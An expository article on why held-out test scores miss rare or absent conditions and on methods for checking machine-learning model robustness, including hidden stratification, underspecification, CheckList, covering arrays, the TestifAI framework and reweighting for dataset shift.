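# Checking a model's robustness under conditions its test data omit, using interpretable structure

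## What a held-out test measures and which cases it leaves out

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To test it, developers set aside some labelled examples before training and afterwards compare the model's answers on them with the labels. These examples are the held-out test set, and the share of wrong answers is the standard estimate of the model's error. The estimate is useful for cases like those in the set, but it is a weak guide to conditions that the data collectors rarely or never met, such as a road sign in thick fog at night or a dialect that no speaker in the recordings had.

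Researchers check a model under such conditions in four main ways. They can vary the inputs and watch the outputs, without looking inside the model. They can build the model from parts that a person can read and check one at a time. They can prove mathematically that the model behaves correctly over a whole set of inputs. For a network that is already trained, they can try to work out which algorithm training produced and examine it.

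### What the score estimates

Write P for the source of the data, meaning whatever process delivers the images, sentences or patients together with their correct labels. For a model f, let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the model's answer on input x differs from the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. The quantity that developers want is the expected loss

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) is a random case from P.

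The risk R(f) is the average error of a model f on fresh cases from the same source, P. Nobody has every case, so R(f) has to be estimated. The test error is the same average over n test examples, and it estimates R(f) without bias if those examples come independently from P and had no influence on training or on the choice of model. With 5,000 test examples and an error near 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly ±0.6 points.

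*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a passed test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. If we divide P into conditions, where p_c is the share of cases under condition c and e_c is the error on those cases, then R(f) = Σ p_c e_c. A condition with a tiny share adds almost nothing to this sum, however high its error, and one that never occurs in P adds nothing.

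The usual error bar also leaves out variation between training runs. It describes only how far the score would move if the same model were tested on different items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training language models to reason in such a language, put this sampling error at 3.4 points either way for a benchmark of 1,000 items. Repeating the training with only the random seed changed moved the score about twice as much.

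Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, point out that many language benchmarks don't define the population P, so nobody can tell which texts the score is meant to cover. They discuss a model that finds protein modifications in biomedical abstracts. Its precision (the share of its positive findings that were correct) was 62.5% on the test set, but when experts checked 30 of its high-confidence findings in other abstracts, only 6 were correct. The model's answers closely followed surface patterns, such as the distance between protein names, that were present in both the training and test data because both came from a random split of one dataset. The researchers saw this as a sign that the lower precision had a cause other than a difference in distribution between the test set and the new abstracts.

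### Robustness, conditions and distribution shift

Here, a condition is a describable circumstance of an input that may change how well the model does, such as fog, a dialect or a patient group. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. A distribution shift is a change of source between training and use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the retinal photographs taken in clinics in Thailand, because the lighting was poor.

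Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when stated conditions change. Freiesleben and Grote define it using four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain that limits the changes, and a tolerance. In their notation, the target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every m in the domain, setting M to m changes T by at most the tolerance α. For a traffic-sign reader, the target might be accuracy, the modifier fog, the domain all fog with at least 50 metres of visibility, and the tolerance two percentage points. Nobody can check a claim that a model "is robust" unless it specifies both the domain and the tolerance.

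Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) observe in *TIP* that robustness would need no separate treatment if a developer could test every possible input. The problem exists because test sets are very incomplete. A small grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^65,536 forms, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but no one has a list of the rest.

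### A worked example: 81 combinations of conditions

Consider a classifier that reads traffic signs from a car's camera. Darkness, fog, blur and damage to the sign can each make signs harder to classify. Each condition has three levels (none, mild, severe), which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has 5,000 test images and that each condition is severe in 5% of them, independently of the others.

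| Severe levels that must occur together | Expected number among 5,000 images | Chance that the test set has none | Random images needed, on average, to collect 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given level | 250 | practically zero | 1,180 |
| A given pair | 12.5 | below 0.001% | 23,600 |
| A given triple | 0.6 | 54% | 472,000 |
| All four | 0.03 | 97% | 9.4 million |

The last column uses 59 because a classifier must get at least that many images right, with no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. The developer has about 12 images for each pair. If the classifier gets all 12 images of severe fog with severe blur right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate e for such images is still 22%, the solution of (1 − e)¹² = 0.05.

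Now suppose the classifier fails on every image with severe darkness, severe fog and severe blur. These make up 0.05³ of all images, so the failure lowers accuracy by 0.0125 percentage points. The uncertainty in the overall score is nearly fifty times as large. Yet a fleet of cars that reads a million signs a day would encounter this combination about 125 times daily.

Treating the conditions as independent is a simplification. On real roads, fog and darkness may well occur together, which would make some combinations more common than in the table and others even rarer. To correct the counts, the developer would have to know how the conditions depend on each other, and the test score does not include that information.

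### What known structure could add

Combinatorial testing reduces these counts by picking a small set of tests that together cover every pair or triple of levels. The other methods rely on interpretable structure, meaning parts of a model whose role a person can state and check. Suppose the developer knew that each of the four conditions lowers the classifier's score for the correct sign by its own fixed amount, and that these amounts add up. Nine checks, one without any of the conditions and two for each condition, would then be enough to determine the score for all 81 combinations.

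An abstraction is a simpler description of a model or its inputs in which one item stands for many concrete ones. Suppose a model computes f(x) = g(a(x)), where a sorts the inputs into a few groups and g uses only the group. All inputs in a group get the same answer, so one check of g covers the whole group. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a health insurance model built to predict patients' future costs from diagnoses, for which there were about 15,000 codes. One version used 264 groups of codes, and a simpler linear version used 32. If two patients' codes fall into the same groups, the linear model receives the same diagnosis information for both.

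The central idea of the structural methods is that known structure lets one check stand for many inputs. This requires that one answer be correct, or at least acceptable, for every input in a group, and that the description of what the model computes be accurate. If blur and fog interact inside the traffic-sign classifier, for example, nine checks establish nothing about the other 72 combinations.

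### Cases that are rare or absent

Tests miss cases for different reasons, and more data does not fix all of them. The simplest reason is that the test set has too few examples of a case, or none. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of how to gather evidence that a learned component is safe, distinguishes two relevant requirements for data. The data must be relevant to where the system will be used; a collection of German road signs would not be relevant for a car in Britain. The data must also be complete, which includes having suitable combinations of features. The survey describes ways to look for gaps, such as searching for large empty regions between samples, but lists measuring completeness over a system's whole field of operation as an open problem.

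The way developers split their data can guarantee that a test omits some cases. If they hold out a random tenth of the training data, that tenth contains only combinations of attributes that also occur in training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) therefore distinguishes such a split from one that keeps whole combinations out of training, since only the second kind measures how a model handles new combinations. Tests can also leave gaps along a scale, such as difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample of difficulty levels and gives a formal account of the levels it covers badly.

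A few examples of the rare case are not much better than none. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for reducing models' reliance on misleading cues. In all but one of its datasets, the minority groups meant to expose the problem had only two samples each. By the arithmetic of the traffic example, two correct answers out of two allow an error rate of up to 78%. Validation scores were used to choose among the models, and they consistently overstated the later test results. Some overstatement is normal when a score is used for selection, but with the more complex cues, the wrong training settings sometimes had the best validation scores, and a model could be chosen because it got both minority samples right by luck.

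### Cases hidden inside an average

A type of case can also be common in the test set and still go unnoticed, because the labels do not distinguish it from the rest of its class. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class such as "lung cancer" contains unlabelled subsets and the model does much worse on some of them.

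Their main example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who looked through the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and 80% of cases had one. The model therefore did best on patients who were already being treated, but a hospital would want it to find untreated cases, which can be fatal.

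The effect also appeared in a hip-fracture detector with a nearly perfect overall AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the cervical part of the bone. These subgroups had only 38 and 81 cases, respectively, but the differences were statistically significant.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets. An expert can list more subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, but this covers only the subclasses the expert thought of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as happened with the drains, but may miss a rare one. An algorithm can group the test cases by the model's own internal features and compare error rates between groups. This worked reasonably well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. On a set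 of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the subclasses.

Recent work in the same field treats the problem as unsolved. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says the standard approach in medicine is still to slice the data by recorded attributes, and notes that this cannot find failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records don't capture. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) finds that clinically important failures often do not correspond to the information developers have.

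### Data that do not settle what the model learns

The remaining reason concerns training more than testing. Several rules may fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns then depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. This does harm only when the models behave differently outside the test data, which they often do.

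They illustrate the point with a textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, the first pair has about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second less than 5%. Measuring the early growth rate more precisely would not distinguish them.

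D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, with identical code and data but different random seeds. On ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's score on the original pictures did not reliably predict its score on any of the corrupted sets.

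A second experiment used ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from retinal photographs. The copies differed from one another more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The comparison used 287 images from the new camera, and the researchers estimated a 0.7% probability that so large a difference would occur by chance.

This failure varies between copies, unlike a better-known one. Some skin-cancer images carry surgical ink because a doctor had already marked the suspicious spot. If the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training data, the most accurate model for those data will use it, and every retrained copy should share the defect. An underspecified procedure produces some copies with the defect and some without, and the developer cannot tell which kind they have from a held-out test drawn from the same source.

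In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. On a test set from the same source as the training data, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

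McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. The copies scored from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object like this, where guessing would give 50%. Their scores were fairly consistent on most other kinds of sentence in the grammar test, so the variation reflects particular conditions rather than general unreliability. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes the 100 copies as two groups, one that used syntax and one that relied on little more than overlapping words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation may require models with stronger inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some rules over others.

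Some of the spread between copies can be noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined this with 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated spread in true error was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread was real. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide for this kind of noise to explain, but the differences in the retinal study are small enough to need this check.

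### How far the ordinary score predicts the rest

Held-out scores are still useful for judging robustness. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared many measurements available before deployment and found that, apart from tests on further out-of-distribution datasets, ordinary classification error was the best single predictor of error on data from other sources. Scores on deliberately corrupted images added no significant information beyond ordinary error. The paper's practical advice was to concentrate on reducing ordinary error.

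Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) dispute that advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On several real datasets, they found that models with better ordinary scores did worse out of distribution, and they argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies selected models for comparison. The two findings are compatible if the first describes a common tendency and the second its exceptions. The tendency also doesn't help with underspecification. Across models of very different quality, a better score usually goes with better results elsewhere, but if 50 copies have the same score, it can't predict which of them will do better elsewhere.

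### The same gap in current language models

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that much larger models trained on far more text are free of the problem seen in BERT and ResNet-50, though they test this less cleanly. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Even among the top models, those with accuracy above 60%, any two disagreed on between 16% and 38% of the questions.

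The differences affected the results when the models did real work. Yang and Wang had eight of them grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The estimated benefit of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when humans graded the essays. The models' disagreement occurred on the benchmark's own questions, so it shows that models with similar scores can make different errors, but not what happens under new conditions. The models also came from different makers, unlike McCoy's 100 copies, so the result cannot isolate the effect of chance in training.

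*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a preprint, tested seven models of the GPT-5 generation under new conditions. On clean, well-ordered case descriptions, all seven did uniformly well, and a statistical test could not distinguish a small 8-billion-parameter model from GPT-5. The researchers then rewrote the same cases the way patients often talk, with irrelevant detail, emotion, contradictions and events out of order. On their own index of how completely and concisely a model extracted the relevant facts, the best model scored 7.8 times as high as the worst. This index measures something other than the accuracy measured on the clean cases, so the factor of 7.8 doesn't directly show how much accuracy was lost. GPT-5 scored high on the index, but in a separate test it reversed its assessment in 27% of cases when the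 patient contradicted himself. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), which stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks, also found that models with high scores were brittle and relied on shortcuts.

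## The case for testing more conditions from outside the model

The medical stress tests of 2025 and 2026 exposed failures that ordinary scores had not revealed. The researchers found them by changing the inputs and reading the answers, without looking inside the models. Many testers think this is the right general response to missing conditions. They see a missing condition as a gap in the test data, so they think developers should list the conditions that matter, collect or create cases of each, and organise the tests so that a manageable number covers many combinations.

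Testing from outside works on any model, including one that a company sells as an online service without letting outsiders examine its internals. It also needs no theory of how the model reaches its answers. If such a theory turns out to be wrong, the conclusions based on it fail too, but an error rate measured on 1,000 foggy images still holds.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, an online guide from the US national measurement laboratory, adds a reason from safety engineering. Engineers who test life-critical aviation software must show that their tests make every decision in the code take each possible outcome, and that each condition within a decision independently affects the outcome. This typically takes 85% or more of the software budget. The method hardly applies to a neural network, whose behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data rather than on written decisions.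 Some researchers count how many neurons their tests activate, but NIST considers it far from clear that such counts have much to do with correctness or safety. It concludes that measuring how well the tests cover the possible inputs may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough.

### Testing one ability at a time

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software engineering. The tester fills in a table whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events or tolerance of typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test.

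A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that test one behaviour. The tester writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and software fills it with every combination of words from prepared lists. Ten negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns would give 2,000 sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial service for detecting sentiment, one of the systems in the study, got 76.4% of such sentences wrong.

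An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. When the researchers replaced one place name with another in tweets about airlines, Google's answer changed in 20.8% of cases. A directional test makes a change whose effect is known in advance. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, but such additions noticeably raised Google's score in 34.6% of cases. Both tests compare two answers from the same model, so they don't require correct labels and take little work to run on new material.

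The study shows how a held-out test can include a condition, in this case negation, and still miss a failure under it because the condition is too broad. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, that other researchers had trained further on film reviews. About 18% of the validation sentences contained some form of negation, and BERT was right on 91.5% of these and RoBERTa on 93.9%. On template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the positive word, as in "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff", the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%.

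These failure rates describe systems from 2019 and 2020 and can't be used to judge current models. But the method is still in use. The 2026 medical study applied the idea behind an invariance test when it rewrote the same cases in the way patients talk.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find failures. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service already used public benchmarks, its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and examples from earlier bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 new tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

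In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. The six with no guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating or more serious. The six with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and the six with both the list and the template software found 6.2. Another person, who had written none of the tests, rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is little evidence that the software helped, but the list alone more than doubled the number of bugs found. Unguided testers each covered about three capabilities, while the others covered more than seven.

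### Covering pairs and triples of conditions

CheckList doesn't specify which combinations of conditions to test. Combinatorial testing does this with a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of levels for any t conditions appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) gives the case of four factors with three levels each, where nine tests cover every pair. The traffic-sign classifier has exactly this shape, with 81 combinations in all, and these nine would do:

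| Test | Darkness | Fog | Blur | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | mild | mild | mild |
| 3 | none | severe | severe | severe |
| 4 | mild | none | mild | severe |
| 5 | mild | mild | severe | none |
| 6 | mild | severe | none | mild |
| 7 | severe | none | severe | mild |
| 8 | severe | mild | none | severe |
| 9 | severe | severe | mild | none |

All nine pairs of levels appear in any two columns. If severe fog and mild blur together make the classifier fail, test 9 will show it. But no row combines severe darkness, fog and blur, the conditions under which the classifier in the earlier example failed. The nine tests include 36 of the 108 possible triples of levels. Covering every triple takes 27 tests. One way to choose them is to number the levels 0, 1 and 2 and keep the combinations whose four numbers add up to a multiple of 3, since any three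 levels then determine the fourth.

The array lists which conditions to produce, but testing a classifier also takes many images under each. An ordinary program with a fault at a certain combination fails whenever that combination occurs, so one test may be enough. A classifier makes some errors under almost every condition, so one image isn't enough. At 59 images per row, as in the earlier calculation, the nine tests take 531 images, compared with 4,779 for all 81 combinations. Simulation makes these numbers easy to reach, because software can add fog and blur to images and the developer doesn't have to wait for a camera to record them.

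How large t should be depends on how many conditions a typical failure involves. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and that all or nearly all failures involved at most six. A program that fails when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, for example, has a two-factor fault. NIST therefore describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as effectively exhaustive, though it accepts that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures, but it recommends adding random tests because a fault may involve more factors than the array covers. *Determining Covering Array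 Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) says only that strengths of four to six come close to exhaustive testing "in some cases".

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software. A line of code usually checks only a few variables, which may explain why so few factors matter. That explanation doesn't apply to a neural network, which combines a large number of inputs at once. Some evidence does come from driving systems. NIST summarises a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li and colleagues in which an array of strength three found every listed type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. NIST also describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it attributes to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. An array of strength three could have missed that combination.

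Developers can also apply the idea to data they already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. A developer can compute this for the test images and list the missing combinations, but must first divide continuous factors, such as fog density, into levels. A classifier that fails only in a narrow range of fog densities could therefore pass if "mild fog" always means one density outside that range.

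### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

A covering array gives no estimate for the combinations it leaves out. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a framework, TestifAI, that runs the tests with one or two perturbations and predicts the results of those with more. A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, such as blur, that should leave the correct label unchanged.

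A configuration σ gives the severity of each perturbation. For example, σ = (2, 4, 2) could mean contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. The robustness score of a configuration is

r_σ = (1/n) Σ 1[M(π_σ(x_i)) = y_i],

where M is the model, π_σ(x_i) is input i after the perturbations, y_i is its correct label, and the bracket counts 1 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. The score r_σ is the model's accuracy on the changed inputs.

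Three perturbations at six levels each, where level 0 means no change, give 6³ = 216 configurations. Arif and colleagues sort them by order, the number of perturbations above level 0. One configuration has none, 3 × 5 = 15 have one, 3 × 5² = 75 have two, and 5³ = 125 have all three. If the sequence in which the software applies the perturbations also matters, the total rises to 916.

TestifAI first runs the 91 tests with at most two perturbations. For each input, it records the configuration and whether the model was right. To save time, it processes inputs in batches and stops a test once the score has settled. It then trains a random forest on these records. This is a collection of 100 decision trees, each of which divides the configurations by yes-or-no questions, such as whether blur is above level 2. The forest averages the trees' answers to predict a score for each of the 125 remaining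 configurations. The user can ask for the average score over a region, such as all configurations with zoom above level 2.

Arif and colleagues tested the framework on five tasks.

| Task | Test inputs | Accuracy on unchanged inputs | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs | 10,000 | 94.7% | noise, brightness, compression, contrast |
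| Objects in driving scenes | 1,000 | 82.2% | shift, scale, contrast, brightness |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, video errors, blur, overexposure |
| Duplicate questions | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation |

For comparison, they also ran every configuration in full. They report an aggregate prediction error below 7% and 60–80% fewer inferences (runs of the model on an input). Skipping the 125 third-order tests alone cuts inferences by 58%. Stopping tests early increased the reduction to 62–83% on the image tasks but made no difference on the language task.

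The errors were unevenly spread. Over 90% of the predictions for the 216 configurations were within 0.1 of the true score, but the forest's training data included 91 of them. If all the errors above 0.1 were among the other 125, as many as one in six predictions for unseen configurations could have been off by more than 0.1. The hardest region has all three perturbations at level 3 or higher, and TestifAI runs none of its 27 configurations. The largest error in the average score for this region was 0.109.

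There is reason to expect errors there, because a random forest predicts by averaging outcomes in the training records and so can't predict a score below the lowest one measured with two perturbations or fewer. If a third perturbation lowers the score below that, the forest will overestimate the model's robustness. The results may also look slightly better than they should, because Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings using some actual third-order results, which a user who skips those tests wouldn't have.

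Four perturbations give 1,296 configurations, but only 171 involve two perturbations or fewer. Predictions from those 171 were about as accurate as in the three-perturbation case. Running the configurations with fewer perturbations first also gave lower errors than running the same number chosen at random. This is reasonable evidence that, on these five tasks, results from pairs of perturbations contain much of the information about larger combinations. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when an effect appears only with three or more perturbations, and suggest running a modest number of three-perturbation tests when a tester suspects this.

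### What the product rule assumes

Arif and colleagues point out that if perturbations act independently, one could multiply the first-order scores instead of using the forest. Suppose the model is right on 90% of inputs under the first perturbation alone, 80% under the second and 70% under the third. Multiplying gives a predicted accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three.

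The word "independently" can mean two things here, and the product rule requires both. The first is that the perturbations do not interact, so the model fails on an input under all three together only if it would fail under at least one of them alone. The second is that failure under one perturbation does not make the same input more or less likely to fail under another.

Assuming no interaction between perturbations, the true score depends on how much their failures overlap. If the model fails on the 10 hardest of 100 images under the first perturbation, the 20 hardest under the second and the 30 hardest under the third, it is still right on 70 images under all three, so the true score is 0.7. If each perturbation instead causes failures on different images, 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 fail and the score is 0.4. The figure of 0.504 is one possibility between these limits.

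Some overlap is almost certain, because inputs the model gets wrong without any perturbation will usually stay wrong. The driving model was 82.2% accurate on unchanged images. If three perturbations had no effect, each would score 0.822, and so would their combination, but the product rule would predict 0.822³ = 0.555. Dividing each score by the original accuracy before multiplying would remove this error, but not the error from overlap among harder images.

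TestifAI can check the rule against the 75 second-order results, using a chi-squared test to decide whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. If all the pairs fit the rule, Arif and colleagues think the triple probably does too, but this doesn't follow mathematically. For example, the images could fall into four equal groups, with the model coping with the first perturbation in groups 1 and 2, the second in groups 1 and 3, and the third in groups 2 and 3. Each perturbation alone then scores 0.5 and each pair scores 0.25, as the rule predicts. For all three together, the rule predicts 0.125, but the true score is 0 because there is no group in which the model copes with all three. Such an arrangement may be unusual in practice, but only a third-order test would rule it out.

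### Reweighting cases already collected

A hospital whose doctors order different blood tests is harder to simulate than blur in a photograph. Testers can instead give some cases in their existing test data more weight than others. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) use this reweighting in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* to find the change in chosen variables that would harm a model most.

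The user first divides the variables. Those in Z, such as a patient's age and disease status, must keep their distribution. Those in W, such as whether a doctor ordered a certain test, may change. The user also chooses a proportion 1 − α, and the method looks for the subsample of that size with the highest average loss:

R_α = max over h of (1/(1 − α)) E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α.

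Here μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on cases with given values of W and Z, and h(W, Z), between 0 and 1, is the share of those cases that goes into the subsample. The constraint keeps the sampled proportion the same for every group in Z, so the mix of patients stays the same and only the doctors' behaviour changes.

Suppose a hospital orders a blood test for 10% of its healthy patients. A diagnostic model misdiagnoses 20% of the tested patients and 2% of the untested ones, so its error on healthy patients is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. The worst half, selected by h, contains all the tested patients and enough untested ones to make up the rest. Tested patients are then 20% of the subsample, and the error rises to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. This estimates the model's error on healthy patients at a hospital that tests them twice as often.

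Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They evaluated the model on 10,000 patients from the emergency department of Hospital A, which ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients. Hospital B, which is in the same network and has similar patients, ordered it for 23%. The worst 39% of Hospital A's sample also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on this subsample was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at Hospital B.

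This is a useful check because the estimate used no data from Hospital B. But the method is only meant to give a lower limit on accuracy under the chosen kind of change, so accuracy at Hospital B could have been much higher without contradicting the estimate. One pair of hospitals can't show how often the estimate will be this close.

The analysis also found that in the subsamples where the model did worst, having sepsis and having had the test were less closely related than usual. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the testing rate lowered accuracy only slightly. A second model, trained to be stable under such changes, did better in the worst subsamples, and significantly better in those containing 10% of the patients or fewer.

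Such small subsamples contain few informative cases. About 2.1% of the patients in the full data had sepsis. If the evaluation sample had the same share, the worst tenth of its 10,000 patients would include about 21 with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(1 − α)². They also note that the machine-learning methods used to estimate μ may smooth over small regions with high loss, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

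Thams, Oberst and Sontag object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) that it is hard to choose a realistic size for the subsample. In their example, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick patient, so a poor result there would be little evidence of how the model would perform at any real hospital.

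The user therefore describes the change directly. In the simplest version, a shift adds a fixed amount δ to the log-odds that a patient is tested. If doctors test 27% of healthy patients, δ = 1 raises this to 50%. To estimate the model's loss after the shift, the user counts each tested healthy patient 0.50/0.27 ≈ 1.9 times and each untested one 0.50/0.73 ≈ 0.7 times. The user can set δ separately for sick and healthy patients to limit how far the two testing rates move apart.

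With many variables, searching for the worst shift by reweighting is slow and can be unreliable. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation for small shifts:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ,

where ℓ is the loss, δ is now a list of shifts, and g and H describe the slope and curvature of the average loss at δ = 0. Both can be estimated from the original data, and the worst δ up to a given size is then quick to compute.

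Thams and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicted gender from artificial face images, which let them generate new data under each shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts changed how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. Accuracy was 91.2% before any shift. The worst shifts found with the approximation lowered it to 87.4% on average, while those found with direct reweighting lowered it only to 88.9%. Direct reweighting had predicted 82.1% for its own shifts, so its estimate was much less reliable. When they allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop reached 23%.

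### Why reweighting cannot reach absent conditions

Each of these estimates is essentially a weighted average over recorded cases. For a given shift, reweighting gives (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on case i and w_i is its new weight. A condition with no cases adds no term to the sum, whatever the weights. Thams and colleagues prove that their shifted distributions contain the same possible cases as the original, with only the frequencies changed. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will do in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

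The traffic-sign example already reaches this limit, since its test set more likely than not has no image with a given triple of severe levels. If it has exactly one, the estimated error is either 0% or 100%. Even with enough data, the worst-subsample method could not make the triple common, because it can multiply a case's weight by at most 1/(1 − α). At 1 − α = 0.1, a triple that makes up 0.0125% of the images could rise to at most 0.125%.

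To estimate errors under a condition missing from the test data, testers need new cases or an assumption that connects that condition to the ones they have measured. TestifAI uses both, creating cases for pairs of conditions and assuming that they are informative about triples. Some researchers also extrapolate from a model's hardest cases to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

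### Conditions that nobody can simulate or sample

The main objection to testing from outside is that it covers only conditions someone can simulate or sample. Simulations may also be inaccurate. Simulated fog, for example, does not reproduce everything that real fog does to a camera, so a model can be robust to one but not the other. The 2022 comparison of measurements described earlier gives another reason for caution about simulated conditions, because scores on deliberately corrupted images added no significant information beyond ordinary error.

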